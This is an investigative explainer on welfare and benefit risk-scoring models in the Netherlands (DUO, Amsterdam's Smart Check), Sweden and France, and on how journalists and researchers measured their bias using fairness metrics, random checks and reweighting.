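Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that Dijkgraaf called the new figures "lamentable" when they came out in May 2024. In October, a Dutch court ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a check that had indirectly discriminated against the student. The data protection authority published its findings on 11 November. DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a summary of the decision, reports that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. The authority held that DUO had therefore processed students' data unlawfully.

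On the same day, the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. It promised to reverse every decision made between 2012 and June 2023 that was based on the profile. Students don't have to prove that DUO was wrong about their address. This spares people like Maureen another dispute over evidence, but some students who did abuse the grant will also benefit.

Amnesty International argues that the apology was incomplete because it covered only origin. A vocational student whose family had always lived in the Netherlands also got extra risk points for their level of education. In this area, the Dutch Equal Treatment Act bans only racial discrimination, so it would not help that student. The constitution's ban is broader, and in 2022 the education minister accepted that it covers discrimination by educational level.

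The ministry still wanted to return to risk-based checks, and began working on a new approach in September 2024. Amnesty International wants such profiling prohibited unless an agency can first show that its system does not discriminate, and regards random selection as fairer. Random checks spread the burden evenly but find less misuse for the same number of visits.

### Searching for bias without demographic data

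Most organisations cannot obtain figures like those from Statistics Netherlands, and European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, therefore used a method called Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering to test whether a program could have found the disparity without data on origin.

The program needs each person's features and a number showing how the model treated them. Here the number was 1 for a student in the high-risk group and 0 for anyone else, so its average in any group is the group's flag rate. The program starts with all students in one cluster and divides them into two by grouping those with similar features. It keeps a division only if both new clusters are large enough. It then chooses the cluster in which the number varies most and tries to divide that one. For a cluster with flag rate *p*, the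 variation is:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest when half the students are flagged, so the program concentrates on clusters that mix flagged and unflagged students. It stops when it can't find another split that leaves both parts large enough.

A program that searches for differences will find some by chance. To guard against this, the researchers found the clusters using 80% of the students and tested them on the remaining 20%. They also applied a stricter standard of significance because they were testing several clusters at once. After they had excluded students with unknown risk, the 2014 data produced three clusters:

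| Students | Characteristics | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | All at university, typically far from parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Often in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | More often at vocational college and close to parents | 50% | 41% |

The program did not produce the last column. The researchers added it afterwards from the Statistics Netherlands figures. There were 160 possible combinations of education, age and distance. If *n* is the number of students with a given combination and *q* is the share of them with a non-European migration background, the estimate for a cluster is the weighted average over its combinations:

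$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{\sum nq}{\sum n}$$

Without that column, the result shows that DUO gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents. DUO's points table already showed this, because the program used the same three features as the profile. A reader had to know who attends vocational college and which families live close together to suspect indirect discrimination. Statistical significance would not have helped much with that judgment. The middle cluster's flag rate in the test data was only two percentage points below the rate for everyone else, but the difference was highly significant because there were so many students.

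Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must still decide whether a difference is unlawful. The experts would also need to look beyond the scores, because the tool examined only the risk profile, and most of the disparity in home visits arose later, when staff went through the list by hand.

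## Sweden's checks on parents of sick children

DUO had checked too few students at random to compare how often different groups misused the grant. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) used a predictive model to find mistakes in claims for a parental benefit, and in 2017 it also checked about a thousand claims at random. Journalists who obtained both sets of results found that the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although the random checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men.

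### How the agency chose whom to check

When parents stay at home with a sick child, temporary parental allowance normally replaces just under 80% of their lost pay, up to a ceiling. Until the end of 2012 parents needed a signed certificate from the child's preschool or school. The government abolished the certificate because of the paperwork, and the agency developed a risk profile to compensate. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018), a study written for the agency about wrong payments, describes how the checks worked.

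Caseworkers asked the parent's employer and the child's preschool whether the parent and child had really been absent, and from November 2016 they did this before the agency paid. If a caseworker found a mistake, the next step depended on the parent's risk profile, so the same mistake could lead to a fraud investigation for one parent but not another. Parents with a high risk and a certain amount of earlier claims went to a "control investigation", the agency's procedure for suspected fraud, without a caseworker first judging whether the mistake looked deliberate. For other parents, the agency monitored later claims.

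Many of the possible mistakes are ordinary. A parent might enter the wrong day or claim for a public holiday. Part-time workers may not know what to enter as their normal hours. From 2015 the agency recorded every mistake, however small.

The profile was good at finding mistakes. In 2017 the agency found them in 34% of the randomly chosen claims and for 64% of the people the profile selected. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the second counts people, some of whom had several claims checked, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

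### Three years of refusals

Lighthouse Reports, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, first asked the agency about its models in October 2021. The agency refused nearly every request over the next three years, arguing that fraudsters could use the answers to avoid detection. As a test, the reporters requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

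In 2018 ISF, the state inspectorate that supervises the agency, reported that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", a finding the agency rejected. The agency had refused to give the reporters the dataset behind that report, but ISF released it at their request.

The data covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether each investigation found a mistake. The agency had picked 1,047 of them at random and used the model to pick the other 5,082. ISF supplied separate versions broken down by sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income and education. In Swedish statistics, people have a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. Because nobody could link the versions, the reporters could not examine women of foreign background as a group. They also never saw the model's code or features, so they could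 not tell from the data how the differences arose.

Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to represent all 977,730 people who applied that year and compared it with the people the model had selected. In the table, a ratio of 2 means the first group's figure is twice the second group's.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
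| Foreign / Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so the chance of a wrongful flag was small for everyone.

### What random checks add

The random sample makes it possible to test whether Swedish women were selected more often because they made more mistakes. In most of the earlier cases, defenders of the models could give this kind of explanation for differences between groups. The sample contained about 460 men and 587 women. With mistakes in about a third of claims, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes is roughly six percentage points. If men made mistakes in 30% of claims, women would have had to make them in 45% to account for how often they were selected, and a sample of this size would almost certainly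 have revealed such a gap.

The model's flags were right less often for women than for men, so women did worse on both of the measures at issue in the COMPAS dispute, precision and the false positive rate. The lower precision also counts against a better defence of the model, which is that it picks only one applicant in 190, and there might be more women than men among such extreme cases even if the averages are equal. If that explained the disparity, one would expect the flags on women to be right at least as often as the flags on men.

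The finding on people of foreign background is harder to interpret. Flags on them were 1.2 times as likely to be correct as flags on people of Swedish background. To make flags equally likely to be correct for both groups, the agency would probably have had to flag more people of foreign background or fewer people of Swedish background. Yet people of foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as people of Swedish background who had made none.

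As with COMPAS, the conflict probably comes from a difference in base rates. If the overall rates that Arnek and Lovén reported (34% in random checks and 64% among those selected) also hold for this dataset, the ratios in the table imply that people of foreign background made mistakes roughly one and a half times as often as others. That would justify some of the extra checks, but it would not show that these people were less honest. If more of them worked irregular shifts, for instance, they would have had more trouble with the question about normal hours. People without a degree and people on lower incomes also had more wrongful flags but higher precision.

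### The equal-burden test

Lighthouse Reports also applied a test, proposed by Petersen and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark, that allows for differences in base rates. A model meets the condition of equal burden if each group's share of the people flagged equals its share of the people who made mistakes in a representative random sample. If *f* is a group's flag rate and *p* its base rate, this amounts to:

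$$\frac{f_A}{p_A} = \frac{f_B}{p_B}$$

The Swedish model fails this test, while the invented welfare office would pass because group B had twice the flags and twice the mistakes. Women made up 56% of the random sample and made no more mistakes than men, so they accounted for at most about 56% of the people who made one. But with a selection ratio of 1.5, they made up about 66% of the people flagged. People of foreign background were also flagged too often, because even a mistake rate one and a half times as high would not justify a selection rate almost two and a half times as high. Lighthouse Reports found the same for people without a degree and people on lower incomes.

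The test does not measure whether the flags are right. An agency that flagged people at random within each group, in proportion to the group's mistakes, would pass. The test also depends on the random checks finding mistakes equally well in every group.

ISF had used a similar test in 2018, comparing each group's share of the mistakes found through random checks with its share of the mistakes found using the model. The agency replied that it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

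### The agency's own fairness procedure

The agency then designed a procedure of its own, which the reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information request. It has two statistical steps:

1. Compare a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency does no further tests for that group.
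2. For a group that failed, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a second failure.

If a group fails both steps, a unit in the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

These limits are very wide. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so they fail the first step only when their share of the people selected drops to 21.97%. Just short of that point, women make up 78.03%. The ratio between the two selection rates is then:

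$$\frac{78.03/56.06}{21.97/43.94} = \frac{1.39}{0.50} \approx 2.8$$

The model could therefore have selected women at almost 2.8 times the rate of men without failing, and the real ratio of just over 1.5 was well below that limit. For two groups of equal size, the limit is a ratio of 3, so the income ratio of 2.97 would narrowly pass if half the applicants had incomes below the median.

The second step is even less strict. Women make up 66% of the people selected, and the measured difference in precision lowers their share of the correct flags to about 64%. The agency allows a gap of ten points, so this two-point gap passes. If the flags had been right for 75% of the men and only 50% of the women, women's share of the correct flags would have been 56%, which would also pass. A group that makes up 9% of the people selected cannot fail for having too few correct flags, even if every flag on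 its members is wrong, because its share can fall by at most nine points.

When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, the only group to fail the first step was people with a university education, whose share had halved. They passed the second step, so the agency would have had no reason to adjust the model. Neither step uses the rate of mistakes in each group, which the agency could have calculated from its own random checks. The agency confirmed that it used the procedure but would not disclose the results or how often it had run it.

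### How a mistake became fraud

The agency cited the scale of fraud to justify the model and the secrecy around it. It estimated that it wrongly paid out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in temporary parental allowance, and that SEK 800 million of this went to parents who cheated.

The estimate came from a random sample of applications. Caseworkers worked out which days the agency had paid for in error, and found at least one such day in 20.2% of the applications. They did not investigate intent, but the agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that, under this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. If the agency had required four wrong days, the figure would have been just over 6%, and the number of supposed frauds in every 1,000 applications would have fallen from about 50 to about 12.

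The four-day rule is no better as a test of honesty, since parents can get a whole week wrong by mistake or lie about a single day. But the estimate drops by three-quarters when the cut-off moves from two days to four, which makes it weak evidence of widespread cheating. When asked why it had chosen two days, the agency said that an answer would help people who wanted to commit fraud. In their 2018 study, the agency's own analysts, Arnek and Lovén, wrote that they could not tell from the random checks whether mistakes were deliberate. Caseworkers told them that ignorance of the rules was fairly common, though they thought it very likely that some parents cheated.

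Few accusations ended in a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so some of the other parents may well have cheated. Still, these figures do little to support the claim that most of the wrongly paid money went to fraudsters.

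### "A human makes the final decision"

The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. Anders Viseth, who oversees its fraud model, argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also said in November 2024 that applicants entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model flagged them, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

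An investigation can harm parents even when a careful investigator prevents a wrongful refusal, because the agency delayed payments while it investigated. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents who were left without money for essentials. They did not know that a model had selected them, so they could hardly challenge the selection. Under the rules that Arnek and Lovén describe, a high-risk parent with enough earlier claims went to the fraud investigators after any mistake, without a caseworker first considering whether it was innocent. When the reporters asked why the agency had written an equal-treatment procedure if an investigation did no harm, the agency answered only that doing so was "appropriate".

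A stronger objection is that the data were old. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the model may have changed between 2017 and 2024. The agency refused to release newer figures, which could have settled the question.

### The model's withdrawal

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons for the inquiry and asked the agency to describe its model and the personal data it used. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY therefore closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

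The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI Act. It also said that employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. If the data are accurate, the agency can check for many parents whether they were at work, instead of using a model to predict it.

Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles for other purposes. *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), its report to the government, describes one that compares sickness-benefit claims with employers' pay records. The report also describes a pilot aimed at the 8% who, by the agency's estimate, account for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before it introduces an AI system that might create one.

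However, the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found in *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) that seven state agencies, including this one, seldom looked for ethnic discrimination in their decisions unless somebody complained. The agencies could name only two cases decided between 2015 and 2025 in which anyone had proved it. Some were unsure how to investigate without breaking the rules on personal data, although ISF had done so in 2018. The Swedish government accepted that discrimination could go undetected and told the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for it. The audit covered only ethnic discrimination, so it did not address the model's treatment of women.

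## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

While the Swedish agency was refusing to release its data, Amsterdam was testing its own welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before using it. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, asked benefit recipients for advice and gave journalists the code. The first version wrongly flagged too many applicants without Dutch nationality, and the city corrected it. When staff tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned the model.

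### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The applicant may have to wait for the money during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

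The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of its investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since a mistake found before the city pays does not become a debt.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from the features so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, a second would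 investigate and a third would make the decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records could repeat caseworkers' misjudgments of an ethnic group. An explainable model lets people see how each feature affects the score, but not whether the caseworkers were right.

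The records were also unusual. More than half carried the label, Lighthouse Reports found, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### What benefit recipients advised

Amsterdam had an advisory body on welfare policy, the Participatieraad (participation council), with up to 15 members who received benefits or represented interest groups. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* calls them "expert stakeholders" because the model would affect them. City staff presented Smart Check to them in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the Participatieraad advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

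Its objections appear in an account of the project on the city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam. Members thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. In their letter, they put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, about 48 of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt too.

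The city removed age and other features that might lead to discrimination, and reduced the number of features overall. It did not stop the project, and the Participatieraad withdrew. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the members would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefits system. But the members' complaint about democratic control had some basis, because the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing the council rather than consulting it.

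### Choosing what to equalise

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) helps developers choose a fairness measure through a series of questions, including whether they trust the labels. It says most labels can be trusted, but recommends counterfactual fairness when developers don't trust theirs. This measure tests whether a decision would change if a characteristic such as the person's age were different. The city had admitted that Smart Check's label was subjective, so its own handbook gave it a reason to doubt any comparison of error rates.

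Developers who trust the labels must then decide whether the model's intervention helps or hurts people. An investigation can hurt, so developers following the handbook focus on false positives. They can compare the false positive share, the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) or the false positive rate. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, which requires knowing which unflagged applicants had made mistakes.

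Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, of whom 177 did not merit investigation. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, of whom 137 did not. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore wrongly flagged more often, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

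The base rates follow from the same figures. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of a group that did not merit investigation. The base rate *p* is the remainder:

$$p = 1-\frac{\text{false positive share}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

$$\text{Non-Dutch: } 1-\frac{0.1768}{0.4388}\approx 0.60 \qquad \text{Dutch: } 1-\frac{0.1370}{0.2586}\approx 0.47$$

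With base rates this far apart, the measures were bound to conflict in the way proved during the COMPAS dispute. The figures also imply that the model missed 41% of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation and 56% of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.53 times as likely to be flagged but only 1.27 times as likely to merit investigation. The difference in base rates could therefore account for only part of the difference in flag rates, and the model would also fail the equal-burden test used in Sweden.

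These base rates probably don't describe ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports does not specify which city dataset the figures come from, but rates of 60% and 47% resemble those in the training data. The rates also depend on staff judgments, so some of the gap may reflect how staff assessed the two groups.

The choice of measure limited what the city could achieve. Even if it had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not. These rates would have differed because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation. The two measures would nearly agree if only a few per cent of each group merited investigation.

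### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

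The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they reduced this bias. They changed how much each past record counted in training:

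1. They sorted the records into four groups, according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality and whether the application carried the "investigation-worthy" label.
2. They gave more weight to Western applications with the label and to non-Western applications without it. They gave less weight to the other two groups.
3. They trained the model again. An error on a heavily weighted record now added more to the total error, so training worked harder to avoid it.

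Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 non-Western records and 40 of 100 Western ones carry the label. Giving each labelled non-Western record a weight of 0.83 and each labelled Western one a weight of 1.25 makes the labelled records count as 50 in each group. The unlabelled records also count as 50 in each group if the 40 non-Western ones get a weight of 1.25 and the 60 Western ones a weight of 0.83. Half of each group, by weight, now carries the label, so a feature that only reveals nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. But the labels themselves don't change, and any misjudgment by a caseworker remains in the data with a different weight.

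In the city's tests, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. It was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The reweighting did not remove the bias against men. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened afterward. The city later said that in its bias analysis it had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the problem because it asked for figures on parents.

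The gap in false discovery rates also widened, apparently because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often. On the original figures, if the city had cut the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70% without losing any correct flags, 28% of their remaining flags would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. The difference would have grown from 6 percentage points to almost 12. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the proofs from the COMPAS dispute don't go that far, and in this example the gap in flag rates would have shrunk from 18 points to 14.

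Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off. Even if the city corrected that, he argued, the model might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. The figures that Lighthouse Reports received covered only one characteristic at a time, so they could not show whether he was right. They also grouped people by citizenship, so someone born in Amsterdam to immigrant parents, with only a Dutch passport, counted as Dutch. The study of DUO's student checks, by contrast, could compare people by their parents' country of birth.

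### The pilot and the reversal

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The groups with more wrongful flags at each stage were:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tests before the pilot | About equal | Men |
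| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The city may have overcorrected for nationality, but its earlier tests had shown rough equality, and it had not adjusted the weights for sex. The applicants may also have changed, since the applications in the first test dated from the pandemic, when different people may have needed welfare. Staff judgments could also have contributed, since an employee decided whether each flag was justified. If employees cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, they would have recorded more wrongful flags on those groups. But staff had also judged the flags in the first test, which gave the opposite result.

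Chance could also explain the gap. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 people. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women, and random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. But if the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The city's final evaluation was inconclusive about discrimination, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

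The excess of flags is easier to explain. In the pilot, false positives had become much more common relative to false negatives, which suggests that the threshold was too low. The model had learned from records in which about half the applications merited investigation. Suppose that only 7% of new applications did, and that nothing else had changed. The odds attached to a score of 0.56 would then need adjusting:

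$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50}\approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9%, so an application at the threshold would probably have been fine. Lighthouse Reports believes the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam states that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding an application worth investigating hardly changed. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the counts they used. Neither comparison is fully reliable, however. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there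 were no caseworker results from the same period for comparison, but Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model.

### Tests the city ran for the journalists

Lighthouse Reports asked for the city's documents and code in early 2023, and the city complied at once. European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests. City officials ran these on the real data and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports calls this arrangement a "remote access regime" and says it believes it was the first of its kind.

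Officials returned confusion matrices for eight characteristics, including three age limits and two definitions of parenthood. The matrices covered the training data, the first test and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could therefore follow the bias from one stage to the next and calculate measures the city had not chosen.

The journalists had to trust the city's totals, which officials could in principle have altered. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same, but small differences between groups are less certain.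 In the DUO study, Statistics Netherlands did the counting, so the researchers depended less on the agency they were examining.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023, de Zwart recommended stopping the pilot because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about a year more to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot late that month, and the city council backed him in April 2024. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had both approved the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

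Groot Wassink later said that it would have been hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The evaluation was inconclusive, so it could not support a claim that strong. But the city had required that the model not discriminate, and de Koning conceded that the team could not say definitely that the model met this requirement.

The caseworkers who resumed the work after Amsterdam stopped using its Smart Check model had not met the standard for fairness either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that by stopping, the city was also choosing to return to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participatieraad, agreed that the old process discriminated and said that the council's members had always told the city so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, heavy paperwork and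 officials' distrust of claimants.

The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial to see whether bias affected enforcement. The trial would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. As in Sweden, random checks could show how often different groups make mistakes. The letter also says that the city does not record applicants' origin, so officials would need outside data to compare people by migration background.

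Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who helped develop Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Algorithm Audit would still allow profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately, ahead of a legal ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

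## France's scoring of family-benefit recipients

Amsterdam abandoned its model after one pilot, but France's national family-benefits fund, Cnaf (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales), has used successive versions of a model since about 2010 to help choose which households to check. Lone parents head 16% of the households it pays, but in 2024 they accounted for 49% of the checks the model prompted. They receive overpayments more often than other households, but that difference is much smaller than the difference in checks.

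### What the score predicts and what a check involves

Cnaf oversees 101 local offices, called CAFs, which pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month, the model gives each household a score between 0 and 1. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model is designed to find overpayments of more than €600 over six months. That target includes overpayments caused by mistakes as well as those caused by lies.

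Staff at each CAF receive a list of households ranked by score. Cnaf says staff decide whom to check and may consider other things, such as the route for a day's home visits. Figures Cnaf gave to a court show that staff had some discretion. Within a year, they checked 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 63% of those with scores above 0.9. But they checked nearly all households in the top 1%, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting about the model.

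Cnaf also points out that the model prompts less than 1% of all checks, but most of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. Staff carried out 2.5 million checks, and the model prompted 6.5% of these, or about 160,000.

Most checks the model prompts take place in person, according to *Mémoire en réplique*, a court brief by the French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net and its allies. An inspector can visit the home, read documents and question neighbours. The brief cites an account of inspectors counting the toothbrushes in the bathroom. Some visits are meant to establish whether a parent, usually a woman, really lives alone. A former inspector told La Quadrature du Net (2026) that colleagues may write down the number plates of cars outside and ask the police who owns them.

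Vincent Dubois, who studied the checks for Cnaf, found that inspectors tended to take a household's presence on the list as a sign of fraud and to investigate with that expectation.

### How complex rules lead to honest mistakes

Two of the main benefits are RSA, a minimum income, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages. Both depend on income that recipients declare every three months. A parent with one steady wage has little to report, while a separated parent who moves between short contracts, self-employment and RSA must report several kinds of income in changing amounts.

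Suppose two equally careful parents each get 2% of their figures wrong. Over two years, the first declares one figure each quarter, eight in all, and the second declares four each quarter, 32 in all. Their chances of making at least one mistake are:

$$1-0.98^{8}\approx 15\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.98^{32}\approx 48\%$$

A model trained on overpayments would correctly score the second parent as the higher risk, though not every mistake leads to an overpayment of €600. Cnaf says errors occur because benefits depend on recipients' declarations and the rules are sometimes complex. By its measurements, 31% of lone parents' files contain a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all files.

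Better forms may prevent some of these errors. Since March 2025, the quarterly declaration for RSA and the *prime d'activité* has come with income figures already filled in. According to the minutes, the working group expected this change to make many existing checks obsolete.

### From old code to a published model

La Quadrature du Net asked Cnaf for the model's source code. Cnaf refused to release the version in use, and France's commission on access to administrative documents supported the refusal in December 2022 because the model could uncover fraud. Cnaf did release parts of older versions, which let La Quadrature see the features of the 2010 and 2014 models and simulate scores for households in different situations. After La Quadrature published a report on 27 November 2023, the member of parliament Couturier asked the government in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes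 de la CAF* how it would correct the model and compensate recipients.

The 2014 model raised the score of someone who had recently been widowed, divorced or separated. It also used the number of emails a person had sent and the number of days they had logged in to the CAF's website. These features may have helped predict overpayments, but they have no obvious connection to entitlement to a benefit.

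Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its full code on 15 January. The model does not use nationality, gender, address, logins, contacts with the CAF or the results of earlier checks. Its final score is a weighted combination of two parts. One uses 17 features and covers periods before the pre-filled declarations, and the other uses 11 and covers periods after them.

Both parts use logistic regression. If *s* is the score, each feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a number called an odds ratio:

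$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{starting odds}\times \text{OR}_1\times \text{OR}_2\times\cdots$$

An odds ratio above 1 raises the score, and one below 1 lowers it. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief from January 2026, lists many of the published ratios. These can be used to compare how the first part of the model treats two invented families, each with two young children. In the first, a separated mother earns about the minimum wage when she has work, and has moved on and off RSA. The second is a couple in which the claimant's partner earns twice the minimum wage.

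| Feature | Separated mother | Couple |
|---|---|---|
| Income compared with the minimum wage | About equal: 1.1 | Twice as much: 0.5 |
| Average monthly benefits | €200–1,400: 1.5 | Under €200: 1.0 |
| Average monthly *prime d'activité* | €150–250: 1.9 | None: 1.0 |
| Average monthly RSA | Under €545: 1.3 | None: 1.0 |
| Changes in RSA entitlement over two years | Two or more: 1.3 | None: 1.0 |
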